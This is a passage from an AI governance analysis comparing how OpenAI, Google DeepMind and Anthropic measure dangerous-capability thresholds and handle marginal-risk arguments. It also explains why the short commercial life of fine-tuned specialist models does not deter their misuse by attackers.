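A fixed comparison point solves part of this problem, and all three companies use one in some cases. OpenAI defines its High level for biology and chemistry by how much a model helps a novice compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures the harm from misuse against a world without generative AI. Anthropic's example for new biological and chemical weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Measured this way, the fourth release in the example counts as a 16-point rise, no matter who made the other three.

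However, the same companies let more recent models influence what they do once a model is over the threshold. Under its framework, OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable protection. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. That last condition keeps OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but safeguards could still decline across the industry because every company could lower its own to just above those of the weakest.

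Google DeepMind may consider what other public models can do and how well they are protected. If those models are similarly capable and have few protections, it considers the marginal risk of its own release likely to be low. Anthropic has more procedural requirements for using this argument. When the argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. The report must compare Anthropic's models and protections with those of its competitors. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small.

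A developer that relies on marginal risk should still report F̂ + m against the threshold T, as well as the total rise since a fixed date. If the model is over the threshold, the developer can argue that release would add little harm, but it can no longer claim that the model lacks the dangerous capability.

### Why a short commercial life does not deter misuse

Specialists tend to fall behind quickly. This can make them a poor investment for companies, but not necessarily for attackers, who recover their costs differently. Suppose a company spends $2 million on a specialist that earns an extra $400,000 a month for as long as it stays ahead. The company needs five months to break even. If a new generalist overtakes the specialist after three, the company loses $800,000. An investor who expects this will not pay for the training.

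If an attacker needs a capability just once, the specialist model only has to work on the day of the attack, and a better model released the following week doesn't undo the harm. An attacker may also spend much less than a company, since they have no customers to support and can sometimes download a specialist that somebody else has trained.

How a company delivers its specialist can shorten the model's commercial life further. A business that fine-tuned GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service will lose its model when OpenAI retires the base model, even if the specialist still works well, whereas someone with a copy of an open-weight specialist can keep it indefinitely.

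Rapid progress can still discourage some attackers from fine-tuning. If a stronger open generalist is likely to appear in a few months, a patient attacker may save the money and wait. The delay has some value to defenders, but the danger then comes from the next model's S plus whatever headroom that model has.

An old capability can also become less dangerous if defences improve, though this varies by field. Software companies can use newer models to find and fix the weaknesses that an older hacking model could exploit. In reasoning about how tightly to guard model weights, Google DeepMind counts automated cyber-defence as a possible response to a leaked hacking model, but considers some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats difficult to defend against. A specialist biology model could therefore remain dangerous for years after it is no longer worth selling.
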